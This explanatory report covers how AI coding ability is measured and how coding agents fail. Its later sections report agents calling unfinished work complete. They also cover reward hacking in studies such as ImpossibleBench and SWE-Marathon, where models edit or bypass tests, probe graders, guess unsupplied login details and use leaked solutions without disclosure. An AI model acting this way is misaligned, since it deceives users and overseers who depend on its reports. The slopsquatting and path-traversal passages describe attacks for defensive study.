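Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, because it lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new ones. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March, and by April *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gave the horizon of the same GPT-5 model as three hours.

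The new estimates mostly fall within the old confidence intervals, which is reassuring but does not strongly confirm the trend. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* notes that the two suites share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests.

### When the hard tasks ran out

METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, double its estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for the Opus 4.6 estimate. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." His colleague Ajeya Cotra, in *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, also did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

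METR needs tasks on both sides of the point where a model succeeds half the time to locate that point. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks were hard enough to show where its success rate drops. The upper end of its interval is therefore much further from the estimate than the lower end.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus answered claims that the model had "broken" the graph by noting that this was true only at a 50% success rate. His point about the measurement is fair, because an 80% horizon is several times shorter and so falls where the suite has more tasks.

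### The November 2026 update

METR published its next update on November 20. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the evaluation to tasks estimated to take people much longer and to more open-ended work. Citing reporting by The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon of the best models was doubling every 3.6 months.

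Earlier estimates agree well with these two numbers. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January figures. Reaching 40 hours from there takes 2.9 doublings, or about ten and a half months at the reported rate.

The update does not show a new acceleration. Its doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between the January suite's estimates of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a four-month doubling time to the original plot, but the original headline figure was seven months. Four months is close to METR's later estimate for models released since 2023.

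A horizon of a week is also harder to check than a horizon of an hour, because timing several experts for a week or more on each of many tasks is very expensive. Even in January, METR had estimated rather than measured how long 26 of its 31 longest tasks take humans, so "about a working week" is best read as an order of magnitude.

Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. In one, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR (2026) had also tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September on a set of rated conceptual arguments and on a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

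These weak results fit Wei's proposal about verifiable tasks, since a program cannot easily check whether a research idea was worth pursuing. For forecasts of automated AI research, weak judgment is a more serious limitation than an uncertain time horizon, because researchers have to decide what to measure. However, two tasks are a narrow basis for conclusions about judgment in general, and one of them was judged by what METR's own staff would find useful. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised by the result, and said that a fuller understanding would need much more work.

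### What a horizon does not mean

A model's two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human expert, though the most common misunderstanding is that it refers to how long the model works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. A model can also run for days without having a long horizon. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, since different people could do them at the same time. METR counts only work that cannot easily be split up, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes another fault.

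The human experts in the comparison are skilled but new to the code. METR tested how much this matters using issues from one of its own repositories, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. On five of these issues, the models succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratios applied to longer tasks, one that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take a maintainer about two to eight. The ratios may well be smaller for long tasks, because a newcomer spends a smaller share of the time getting to know the code.

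METR's tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any eight-hour job. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score.

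Marcus's main objection to the popular reading is that a 50% success rate is a low standard. An engineer who has to check everything may still benefit from such a model, but nobody could leave it to work alone. METR replies that the 80% horizon has grown at almost the same rate as the 50% horizon, so it expects horizons at higher reliability to follow. If the 80% horizon stays at a quarter of the 50% horizon, it will remain two doublings behind, a delay of 14 months at the old pace and about seven at the new one. Marcus doubts that the trend holds at 95% or 99% reliability, and there are no comparable measurements at those levels.

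### Are the tasks too tidy?

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The first complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic, which METR had acknowledged. They are scored automatically, rarely limit resources, seldom penalize a single mistake and involve no other agents. Their environment usually changes only when the model changes it.

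Kwa and colleagues had tried to measure the effect. For each task of a minute or more, they counted how many of 16 kinds of "messiness" it had, such as a novel situation or a need for real-time coordination. Each additional kind lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict. No model had a success rate above 30% on the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

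METR replies that success rates on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points from the start of 2023 in both the messier and the tidier half. This is good evidence that, within the range tested, models reach a given success rate later on messier tasks but improve just as fast. But the range was narrow. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, whereas the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score 9 to 15. The judgment tasks of November 2026 are closer to the messy end of the scale, and the models did poorly on them.

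Automatic scoring also raises agents' measured performance. METR reports that their results fall substantially when people judge the work as a whole, which is consistent with its finding that maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench patches that pass automatic scoring. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the same criticism with company data, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* does report that agents had a success rate of only 46% on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026.

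Witkin also suspects contamination. About 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 task families that METR used, of which 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks without solutions. However, METR keeps most of its tasks private, and the models did about as well as expected on the five internal issues, which they could not have seen, though five issues are too few to rule out a moderate effect from contamination.

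### Who was timed, and how much it matters

Witkin's most serious charge is that the human times come from too few people. The HCAST team recruited its 140 engineers mainly through METR staff's professional network, and the horizon study had times from about three successful attempts per task. METR also paid the engineers $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly. It offered bonuses for success and speed, including one for the fastest time, but these may not have fully offset the incentive to work slowly.

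METR accepts that its times are probably longer than professionals would need for equivalent work in their own jobs, and attributes this to the newcomers' lack of context. If everyone worked at half speed, every task's length would double, and so would every model's horizon, but the doubling time would not change. The error would distort the trend only if it were proportionally larger on long tasks than on short ones, or the reverse.

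*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for small samples, failed attempts and estimated task lengths, whereas METR's analysis treats each human time as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, since a task that many people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

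The trend could still be distorted if METR gave its harder tasks to better engineers, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the times for easy ones. METR has not published the data ErnestScribbler would need to test this.

### Is a longer task a harder one?

The method assumes that the time a task takes people is a sensible measure of how hard it is for a model. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, calls this premise flawed, though he praises the care that went into the tasks. One task, writing a program to match payments across currencies and time zones, took experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes, and there is no obvious reason why it should be exactly as hard for a model as any other task of that length. Some tasks that people do in seconds, such as simple spatial reasoning, have been difficult for models, while some that take people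 much longer have been easy.

On METR's tasks, the time human experts need predicts the models' success fairly well on average. Kwa and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithm of human time and the models' success. METR fits its curve as if each doubling of human time added the same amount of difficulty, but the correlation doesn't show that it does.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that part using 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function f, which could rise quickly in some places and slowly in others:

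ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and α is a model's ability. The steepness β and the function f are the same for all models. If f is a straight line, the formula reduces to a version of METR's with a single slope for all models. The fitted f was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. The flexible version also predicted results better on tasks left out of the fit.

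Within the flat stretch, a task that takes a person 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes three. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes can therefore take much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4, with a horizon of about four minutes, may have been only slightly weaker than a model with a 15-minute horizon.

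This affects the historical trend more than the current estimates. The best models crossed the flat stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, and December 2024, when OpenAI released o1, which had a horizon of about 40 minutes. Some of the rapid growth measured from 2023 onwards could be because that stretch was easy to cross.

But growth continued beyond the flat stretch. On the January 2026 suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes. Both are above that stretch, and the increase amounts to one doubling every 3.7 months. The interval for Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes, which puts the doubling time between two and a half and six months, still shorter than the original seven. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Their formula does not use release dates,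 so it does not force the horizons to grow at a steady rate.

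## What goes wrong in the code

Benchmark scores and time horizons don't show why models fail. Researchers who read the failed attempts have found that the typical mistakes changed between 2021 and 2026. Early models often wrote programs that crashed, or solved a more familiar problem than the one in the prompt. Current models usually write code that runs, but it may leave out part of the request or contain a security flaw. Agents often report unfinished work as complete.

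### The errors of 2021

Austin and colleagues separated MBPP programs that broke Python's grammar or crashed from those that ran but gave a wrong answer. Even the smallest models got the grammar right about 80% of the time. All types of error became less common as models grew. More than 63% of the largest model's failures were programs that ran but failed a test.

The team also read the problems on which most samples failed. Many of these problems had several requirements, and the model met only some of them. In one problem, the program must find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any part of a string. A typical wrong program counted the 0s and 1s but did not compare parts of the string.

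On other problems, the model instead solved a similarly worded exercise that is more common on the web. One problem was to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. For 3, 9 and 1, the answer is 931, but the model's program looked for the largest number in the list, which is 9.

A person could often correct such mistakes with one sentence. Austin and colleagues had people work with the model on 50 problems, giving up to four one-sentence hints on each. The model solved 30% of the problems without hints, 55% after one hint and just over 65% after four. One hint helped more than giving the model five attempts.

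Some hints pointed out a slip, such as a forgotten import, while others supplied information missing from the request. One problem asked for the most common words in a dictionary, and only the tests showed that the answer should contain exactly four words, sorted by frequency. The model had those tests too but did not infer these requirements from them. It also tended to lose track in longer conversations and rarely managed to return to an earlier version when asked.

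OpenAI found related weaknesses in Codex the same year. It built artificial problems by chaining simple text operations, such as converting a string to lowercase and then removing every third character. Each additional operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. Going from two operations to six would therefore cut it by a factor of 16 to 81, whereas a person who can program two can program six. Current models write programs of more than ten thousand lines, which would be impossible if their success rate still fell this fast.

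Codex also mixed up variables. In one example, the function was supposed to add 3 to y, subtract 4 from both x and w, and return the product of x, y, z and w. Codex's version never changed w and returned only z times w. A test with x = 5, y = 1, z = 2 and w = 6 catches this, because the right answer is 1 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 and the function returns 12. A test with z = 0 would miss it, because both answers would be zero.

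OpenAI also found that Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtly buggy code than when it contained clean code. The difference was larger in bigger models, and telling Codex to write correct code did not remove it. OpenAI had trained Codex to continue text as its training data would, and buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code. OpenAI therefore classed this as a failure of alignment, because the model could have written better code but did not do what the user wanted.

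### Predicting what a program will do

Austin and colleagues also tested whether their largest model could predict what a correct program would return for a given input. It was right at most 29% of the time, whatever the prompt contained. It scored 16.4% when given the program without examples, and 27.2% when given two examples of inputs and outputs without the program. The model was better at guessing a pattern from examples than at following the code, which the team considered far from understanding it.

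Later models do far better on short programs. *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports 85.0% for Meta's Code World Model on CRUXEval, a benchmark of Python functions 3 to 13 lines long. Text outputs accounted for 73% of the errors but only 46% of the answers. Such high scores can be fragile. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 did substantially worse when researchers changed the inputs or rewrote the programs without changing what they do.

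Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, used longer programs, mostly solutions to contest problems. Each of their 400 cases has a short run and a long run of the same program, and the long run may repeat a loop a thousand times. The models could not execute anything. GPT-5.6 Sol did best:

| What the model had to predict | High reasoning effort | Minimal reasoning |
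|---|---|---|
| Final output of the short run | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Final output of the long run | 77.0% | 32.9% |
| Values of variables partway through a loop | 65.5% | 7.8% |
| Values of variables just after the loop | 63.5% | 12.6% |

Most of the ability therefore depends on letting the model work through the program before it answers. Even then, on 30 cases that used one routine from a real software library, the best model got 6 of 120 predictions right and the others got none.

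This weakness matters less for a coding agent, which can run the program. The same team cites an experiment in which Meta trained a smaller version of its model on step-by-step records of running programs. The model's CRUXEval score rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, but its SWE-bench Verified score stayed at about 18%. At least for that model, difficulty predicting outputs was not what limited its ability to fix bugs.

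### Errors that have become rare

Syntax errors were common in 2021, as GPT-3's results on APPS showed. Agents now run their code as they work, so they can see and correct such errors. Zeng and colleagues report that when agents in Multi-step SWE tried to speed up a library, 94.3% of their attempts produced correct output, which means the code in those attempts ran.

Early agents also got stuck in loops of failed edits. *RepoLaunch* (2026) reports that such loops account for under 4% of failures for recent models, down from 23.4% for GPT-4. Agents have also become better at finding the code they need to change, which was a major obstacle on SWE-bench in 2023. Finding the right code was the main problem in 8.7% of the failed runs that *SWE-Next* (2026) examined, and a faulty environment was the main problem in 2.4%.

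*Pairing Matters* (2026) examined 1,100 failed runs of lightweight coding agents and found that 35.1% got stuck in loops without progress or used up their budget. The sample covers several combinations of model and scaffold, so the 35.1% figure is not a rate for the strongest models.

### Incomplete and badly fitting changes

In SWE-Next, 75.7% of failed runs ended with a change that was not good enough. Of the 1,100 failures in *Pairing Matters*, 32.9% were wrong or incomplete fixes, in which the agent edited at least one of the right files and finished its attempt, but the tests failed.

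A change can be incomplete in several ways. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) reviews all 263 final failures in a setting where agents received feedback as they worked. Its categories include leaving out behaviour described in the request or feedback, and writing code that the real program never uses. For example, an agent might write a correct discount calculation that the checkout page never calls. The agent's test of the calculation would pass, but the customer would still pay full price.

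*Failure as a Process* (2026) examines 1,794 annotated runs by seven frontier models on 89 command-line tasks. It concludes that failures mostly come from what an agent wrongly believes or has not found out. It also finds that failures usually start early and often stay hidden until the agent can no longer recover.

Agents sometimes break things that used to work, which was the problem in 5.9% of RepoLaunch's sample of failed repairs. The agents often did not know how to run the project, so they could not check their changes properly. Large changes can do more damage, as they did on LoLBench. In one Multi-step SWE run, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a software library it had not been asked to touch, and the web application then handled two requests differently. Another agent made the same upgrade but undid it after comparing the result with the original application and noticing the difference.

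A change that works can also be unacceptable to the project's maintainers, as METR's review of SWE-bench patches showed. Vrdoljak and colleagues built some of the rules a maintainer would apply into their graders. Of 3,495 runs, the graders capped the score of 7.8% because the change lacked an essential property, and gave 2.3% a zero for breaking a strict rule, such as one against altering the project's own tests.

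The 2.3% understates how often agents break such rules, because only 14 of the 100 tasks had any. Of the roughly 490 runs on those tasks, 80 scored zero, or about one in six. Strong models failed too. On a task about cancelling jobs in a queue, Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much weaker model overall, averaged 75.6%. These rules cover only what a program can check, and much of what maintainers mean by fitting in with a project is harder to check automatically.

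### Invented packages

Models sometimes recommend packages (ready-made pieces of software) that do not exist. Programmers install packages by name from public registries where anyone can publish, so an attacker can publish harmful code under the invented name and wait for people to install it. This attack is called slopsquatting.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, then checked the package names in nearly 200,000 answers against the live registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package mentions were invented.

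An earlier study, which put the same questions to models from 2023 and 2024, found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the newer study, had a rate of 4.8%, so leading open models have caught up. But the lowest rate among commercial models has hardly changed. It was 3.59% in the earlier study, for GPT-4 Turbo, and 3.63% in the newer one, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

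All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registers one could reach users of several companies' models. Such registrations are still rare. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 appeared in a registry within about six months, at least one of them with malware.

The models in this study answered from memory, and one ran with minimal reasoning. The rate in finished software is probably lower, because an agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error message and can look for another. In the most dangerous case, where an attacker has registered the package's name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no error.

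### Security flaws in code that works

Ordinary tests check that a program does what its users want, but security also depends on what it does for someone who wants to misuse it. This Python function saves a file that a user has uploaded to a website:

```python
def save_upload(name, data):
    with open("uploads/" + name, "wb") as file:
        file.write(data)
```

A test that uploads "photo.jpg" and checks that the picture is in the uploads folder will pass. But if somebody uploads a file named "../settings.py", the function overwrites the site's settings, because the two dots mean "one folder up". To catch this, a test has to submit such a name and check that the function rejects it and leaves the settings unchanged.

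In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models on code where human programmers had left real vulnerabilities. They removed the code around 150 such flaws and asked agents to rewrite a function, a file or a larger part of the project, which gave 450 tasks. The instructions described what the code should do but did not mention security. Hidden tests checked separately whether the code worked and whether it was secure.

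Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the programs worked, but the best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working code for 89.1% of the tasks, and that code was also secure for 24.7% of the tasks, so about 72% of its working programs failed a security test.

These rates do not apply to ordinary code, because every task came from code where programmers had already made a serious mistake, and the team favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects. The results show that passing functional tests is almost no evidence of security in such code.

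Across the six models, agents produced working, secure code in 34.3% of attempts where the danger was a memory error, such as writing past the end of a reserved area, but in 0.7% where the danger was revealing information to the wrong people. Checking memory use is part of writing careful code, whereas deciding who may see which data requires thinking about how people will use the program.

More testing does not make code secure if the tests don't check for security flaws. On one task, Kimi K3 had to write code that reads uploaded files in YAML, a common text format for data. It wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a fault they exposed, and the code then passed all 14 functional tests. The code failed all four security tests because it used a standard YAML reader that lets a file specify objects for the program to create. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe version of the same reader.

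Adding a one-sentence request for secure code to the prompt raised GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate from 24.7% to 46.2%, and the share of programs that worked barely changed. Much of the problem was therefore that the model did not write secure code by default, even when it was able to. But it still failed more than half of the tasks with the reminder, which hardly helped with flaws that expose information.

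Coding agents are more likely to write flawed code when the existing code has flaws, much as Codex was when its prompts contained bugs. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested agents on two versions of 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects. The task was the same in both versions, but similar code elsewhere in the project had a safety check in one and lacked it in the other. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the check was missing. In a second experiment, with 96 web applications, the difference between having insecure neighbouring programs and having none was much smaller, at 3.4 points.

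Twenty pairs of tasks is a small sample, but the agents included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the effect has not disappeared in the newest models. Warning the agents about the existing code reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. A separate security review is therefore likely to catch many of the flaws an agent misses while writing. However, the figure comes only from code that contained a flaw, so it does not show how many false alarms such a review would raise.

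### Stopping early and reporting success

A user who does not read the code depends on the agent's account of it. Zeng and colleagues examined how agents ended their work in a sample of 2,157 steps from Multi-step SWE. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and named no shortcoming. In another 26%, it named a failing check or a missing feature but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. It blamed the time limit in only 3%, and the remaining 19% had no final report.

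An agent's report that it has completed a step is weak evidence that it has. Agents failed 65% of all steps and 57% of those they reported as complete without reservation. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were more informative. It failed 43% of all steps and 26% of those it reported as complete without reservation.

Some cases in which an agent called failed work complete may be less serious than they sound. About a fifth of the steps ask for faster code, and on those steps 88.2% of the failed attempts gave correct output but were not fast enough.

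More often, agents were falsely confident because they checked their work against their own expectations. In one task, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program that computes web page layouts. The program passed every public test but gave some elements the wrong size. Only 2 of the public tests covered that type of layout, compared with 22 of the hidden ones. An agent's own tests have the same weakness, since an agent that misreads the specification will build the misreading into them.

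Agents also explained away evidence of errors. Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of two arguments in an email command to satisfy a test it had written, although the official standard in its workspace gave the correct order. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's program returned "not a number" where the documentation required zero. The agent accepted the result because the inherited code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left.

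Successful runs of the same steps did not take noticeably longer. The main difference was that they used an independent check, such as an official test suite or a comparison with the original program. More time alone is unlikely to fix the problem, because agents seldom use the time they have.

Some false reports of completion come from reward hacking, but in the cases described here the agent seems to have tried to do the task and misjudged the result.

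### How labels can mislead

Wrong or inadequate changes make up more than twice as large a share of the failures in SWE-Next as in Pairing Matters. The two papers differ in their agents, their tasks and their rules for sorting failures. SWE-Next sorts failures using signals that its software records automatically. In Pairing Matters, reviewers work down a list of categories and assign the first one that fits. A run that keeps repeating the same steps and then submits an incomplete fix could fit two categories, so its label depends on which one comes first in the list.

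Other studies use different rules for assigning a cause to a failure. The review of 263 failures under changing requirements classifies each one by the earliest mistake that explains the outcome. *SWE-Touch* (2026), in which a user edits the code while the agent is working, has a model judge pick the one cause that best explains the final failure. Suppose an agent misreads a requirement, writes tests that confirm the misreading and reports success. The first rule classifies this as a misread requirement, but a judge picking the best single explanation might call it a failure of checking. SWE-Touch tells its judge not to choose that label merely because the final test failed, because the label would then fit every case.

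Models now do much of this sorting. In RepoLaunch, GPT-5.2 labelled the failures, and its labels differed from manual ones by up to 20%, so the true share of repairs that broke something else could be well above or below 5.9%. In Multi-step SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the final reports without being told which model had written them or whether the step had passed. A second round of labelling gave the same answer 94.5% of the time, which shows that the labels are consistent but not that they are correct, since a model can repeat a mistake.

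Automatic rules can also misclassify code. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted some correct code as invented packages because a Python package can have one name in the registry and another in a program. For example, a programmer installs "PyYAML" but writes "import yaml". Such cases made up 189 of the 1,394 supposed inventions by Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing them and making other corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

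Even correct labels describe only the failures, and bad tests cause some of those. A category can also grow as a share of failures while the error becomes less common. For example, one model might fail 60 of 100 tasks, 15 of them because of incomplete fixes, while a better model fails 20 tasks, 10 of them for that reason. Incomplete fixes would then rise from 25% to 50% of failures, even though the better model makes a third fewer of them.

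## Passing the tests without doing the task

Reward hacking differs from the misjudged work described above because the agent passes without doing the task. In 2026, evaluators found cheating in under 1% to over 80% of runs, depending on the model and on what they counted. One OpenAI model's estimated time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how such runs were scored.

### Why a model may aim at the tests

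Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program runs the tests, and if they pass, training makes whatever the model did more likely. A shortcut that passes the tests gets the same reward as a correct solution, so training makes the shortcut more likely too.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, argues that current models learned to search for leaked answers because some of their training environments contained them. Gui gave models unseen problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for them, mostly on the hardest problems. This result is consistent with Gui's explanation, but it doesn't show where the behavior came from.

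Anthropic has more direct evidence, though it comes from tasks in which models operate a desktop computer. Its September 2026 system card, a report on a model's tests and risks, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Some training tasks had rewarded the model for guessing login details that nobody had given it. Every Claude model tested also tried to guess login details in new tasks that did not reward guessing. Anthropic then found that about half of its computer-use environments rewarded cheating or left room for it, and removed them from future training until it could fix them.

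Contamination and ordinary mistakes can also produce a misleading pass. Suppose a function must calculate postage, and the tests cover three parcels. A model trained on the published solution may reproduce it correctly. A model that gets the rule for heavy parcels wrong may pass because none of the three is heavy. A model that reward-hacks might return the three expected prices without calculating anything. Testing a heavy parcel would expose the wrong rule and probably the hard-coded prices, but not the memorised solution.

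### Tests that contradict the instructions

A score alone doesn't show which of these happened. To get around this, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took problems from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified and had a language model change the tests to contradict the instructions, so that no honest solution could pass.

Each task has two versions. One changes a single test so that it requires a wrong answer. The other keeps the original test and adds a second that requires a different result for the same input. For example, one problem is to count the numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, the numbers divisible by 3 that qualify are 12 and 18, so the correct answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3.

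The model was instructed to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was faulty, so the ideal score is zero. For the SWE-bench tasks, the team discarded any altered tests that passed with the original human fix or with unchanged code, which left 349 tasks. The team could not check the 103 LiveCodeBench problems this way because they had no reference solutions.

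On the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong test, GPT-5 passed 76%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 48%. With contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Stronger models generally cheated more, although the two newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. Cheating rates were much lower on the short LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of those with one wrong test.

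These rates measure how often models cheat when they cannot pass the tests honestly, so GPT-5's rate of three quarters does not apply to ordinary tasks. The model could also read and edit the tests, and it had up to ten submissions, with feedback on each failure.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the prompt. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated on up to 92% with a loose prompt and on 1% with the strict one. One of the loose prompts included an instruction to pass all the tests, which conflicts with following the description. But the rate stayed above 85% without that instruction, so the conflict cannot be the main reason for the cheating. The strict prompt made less difference on the SWE-bench tasks, where it lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

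Letting models end a task by flagging it for a human had a larger effect. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

### Attempts during long projects

On a real project, an agent can succeed without cheating, at least in principle. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks that would each take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, such as rewriting the server-management system Kubernetes in another language. It ran 13 combinations of model and scaffold five times on each task, for a total of 1,300 runs. Every combination had a success rate below 30%.

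A language model then read the record of every run and rated how suspicious it was. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step towards a shortcut, such as probing the grader or opening a solution file. In 10.2% of runs (132), it submitted work containing a deliberate bypass. None of those 132 submissions passed, so the cheating that the audit found did not raise the agents' scores.

The bypass rate also varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of its 200 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0%, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.5%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together account for 96 of the 132 cases, so a different choice of models would have given a very different overall rate.

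The scaffold may matter too. Desai and colleagues classed 57% of GPT-5.5's sampled failures as reward hacking when it ran in an open-source scaffold, and 24% when it ran in OpenAI's Codex. They counted every failure with a sign of cheating as reward hacking, even if the agent would have failed anyway, and the 57% comes from only 42 failures.

### How the definition changes the rate

Opus 4.7 almost never submitted a bypass in SWE-Marathon, but it cheated on 45% of the impossible coding tasks that Anthropic uses in its own testing. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, and All Things How give these rates:

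| Model | No special instruction | With an instruction not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Opus 4.7 was no less inclined to cheat than Opus 4.6 by default, but it obeyed the instruction much more often.

Anthropic's September card also reports cheating during training, where a separate model checks whether Claude tried to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. On a large group of coding tasks, such an attempt earned a reward in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's runs, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts were far more common when unrewarded ones are included. On tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, the checker flagged 20% of Mythos 5.1's runs and up to 28% of the other models' runs. Each rewarded cheat makes later ones more likely,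 so even the small rate of rewarded attempts matters.

In another of Anthropic's tests, the files given to the model already contained the solution. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user. A human programmer might reasonably reuse a fix found in a project's history, so the test measures whether the model discloses where its answer came from.

Two outside benchmarks from late 2026 differ even more. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security company Gray Swan measured a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios, and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the rates at the high end, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

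CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, hides a file with the finished answer in tasks from ten fields, including programming. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* reports that OpenAI's Astra again had the lowest rate of using the file, at 48.2%, and that Grok 4.6 had the highest, at 81.5%. Some of the gap between 0.8% and 48.2% may reflect improvement between versions of Astra. But CheatBench's instructions did not forbid using the file, and many people would not call that cheating.

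### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026 the treatment of cheating left METR without a usable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. Its report gives three estimates from the same runs:

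| How METR counts a run with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose ten runs on 16-hour tasks produce two honest successes, four honest failures and four cases of cheating. The success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if those runs are left out (two of six), and 60% if cheating counts as success. The model's 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours only if cheating counts as success.

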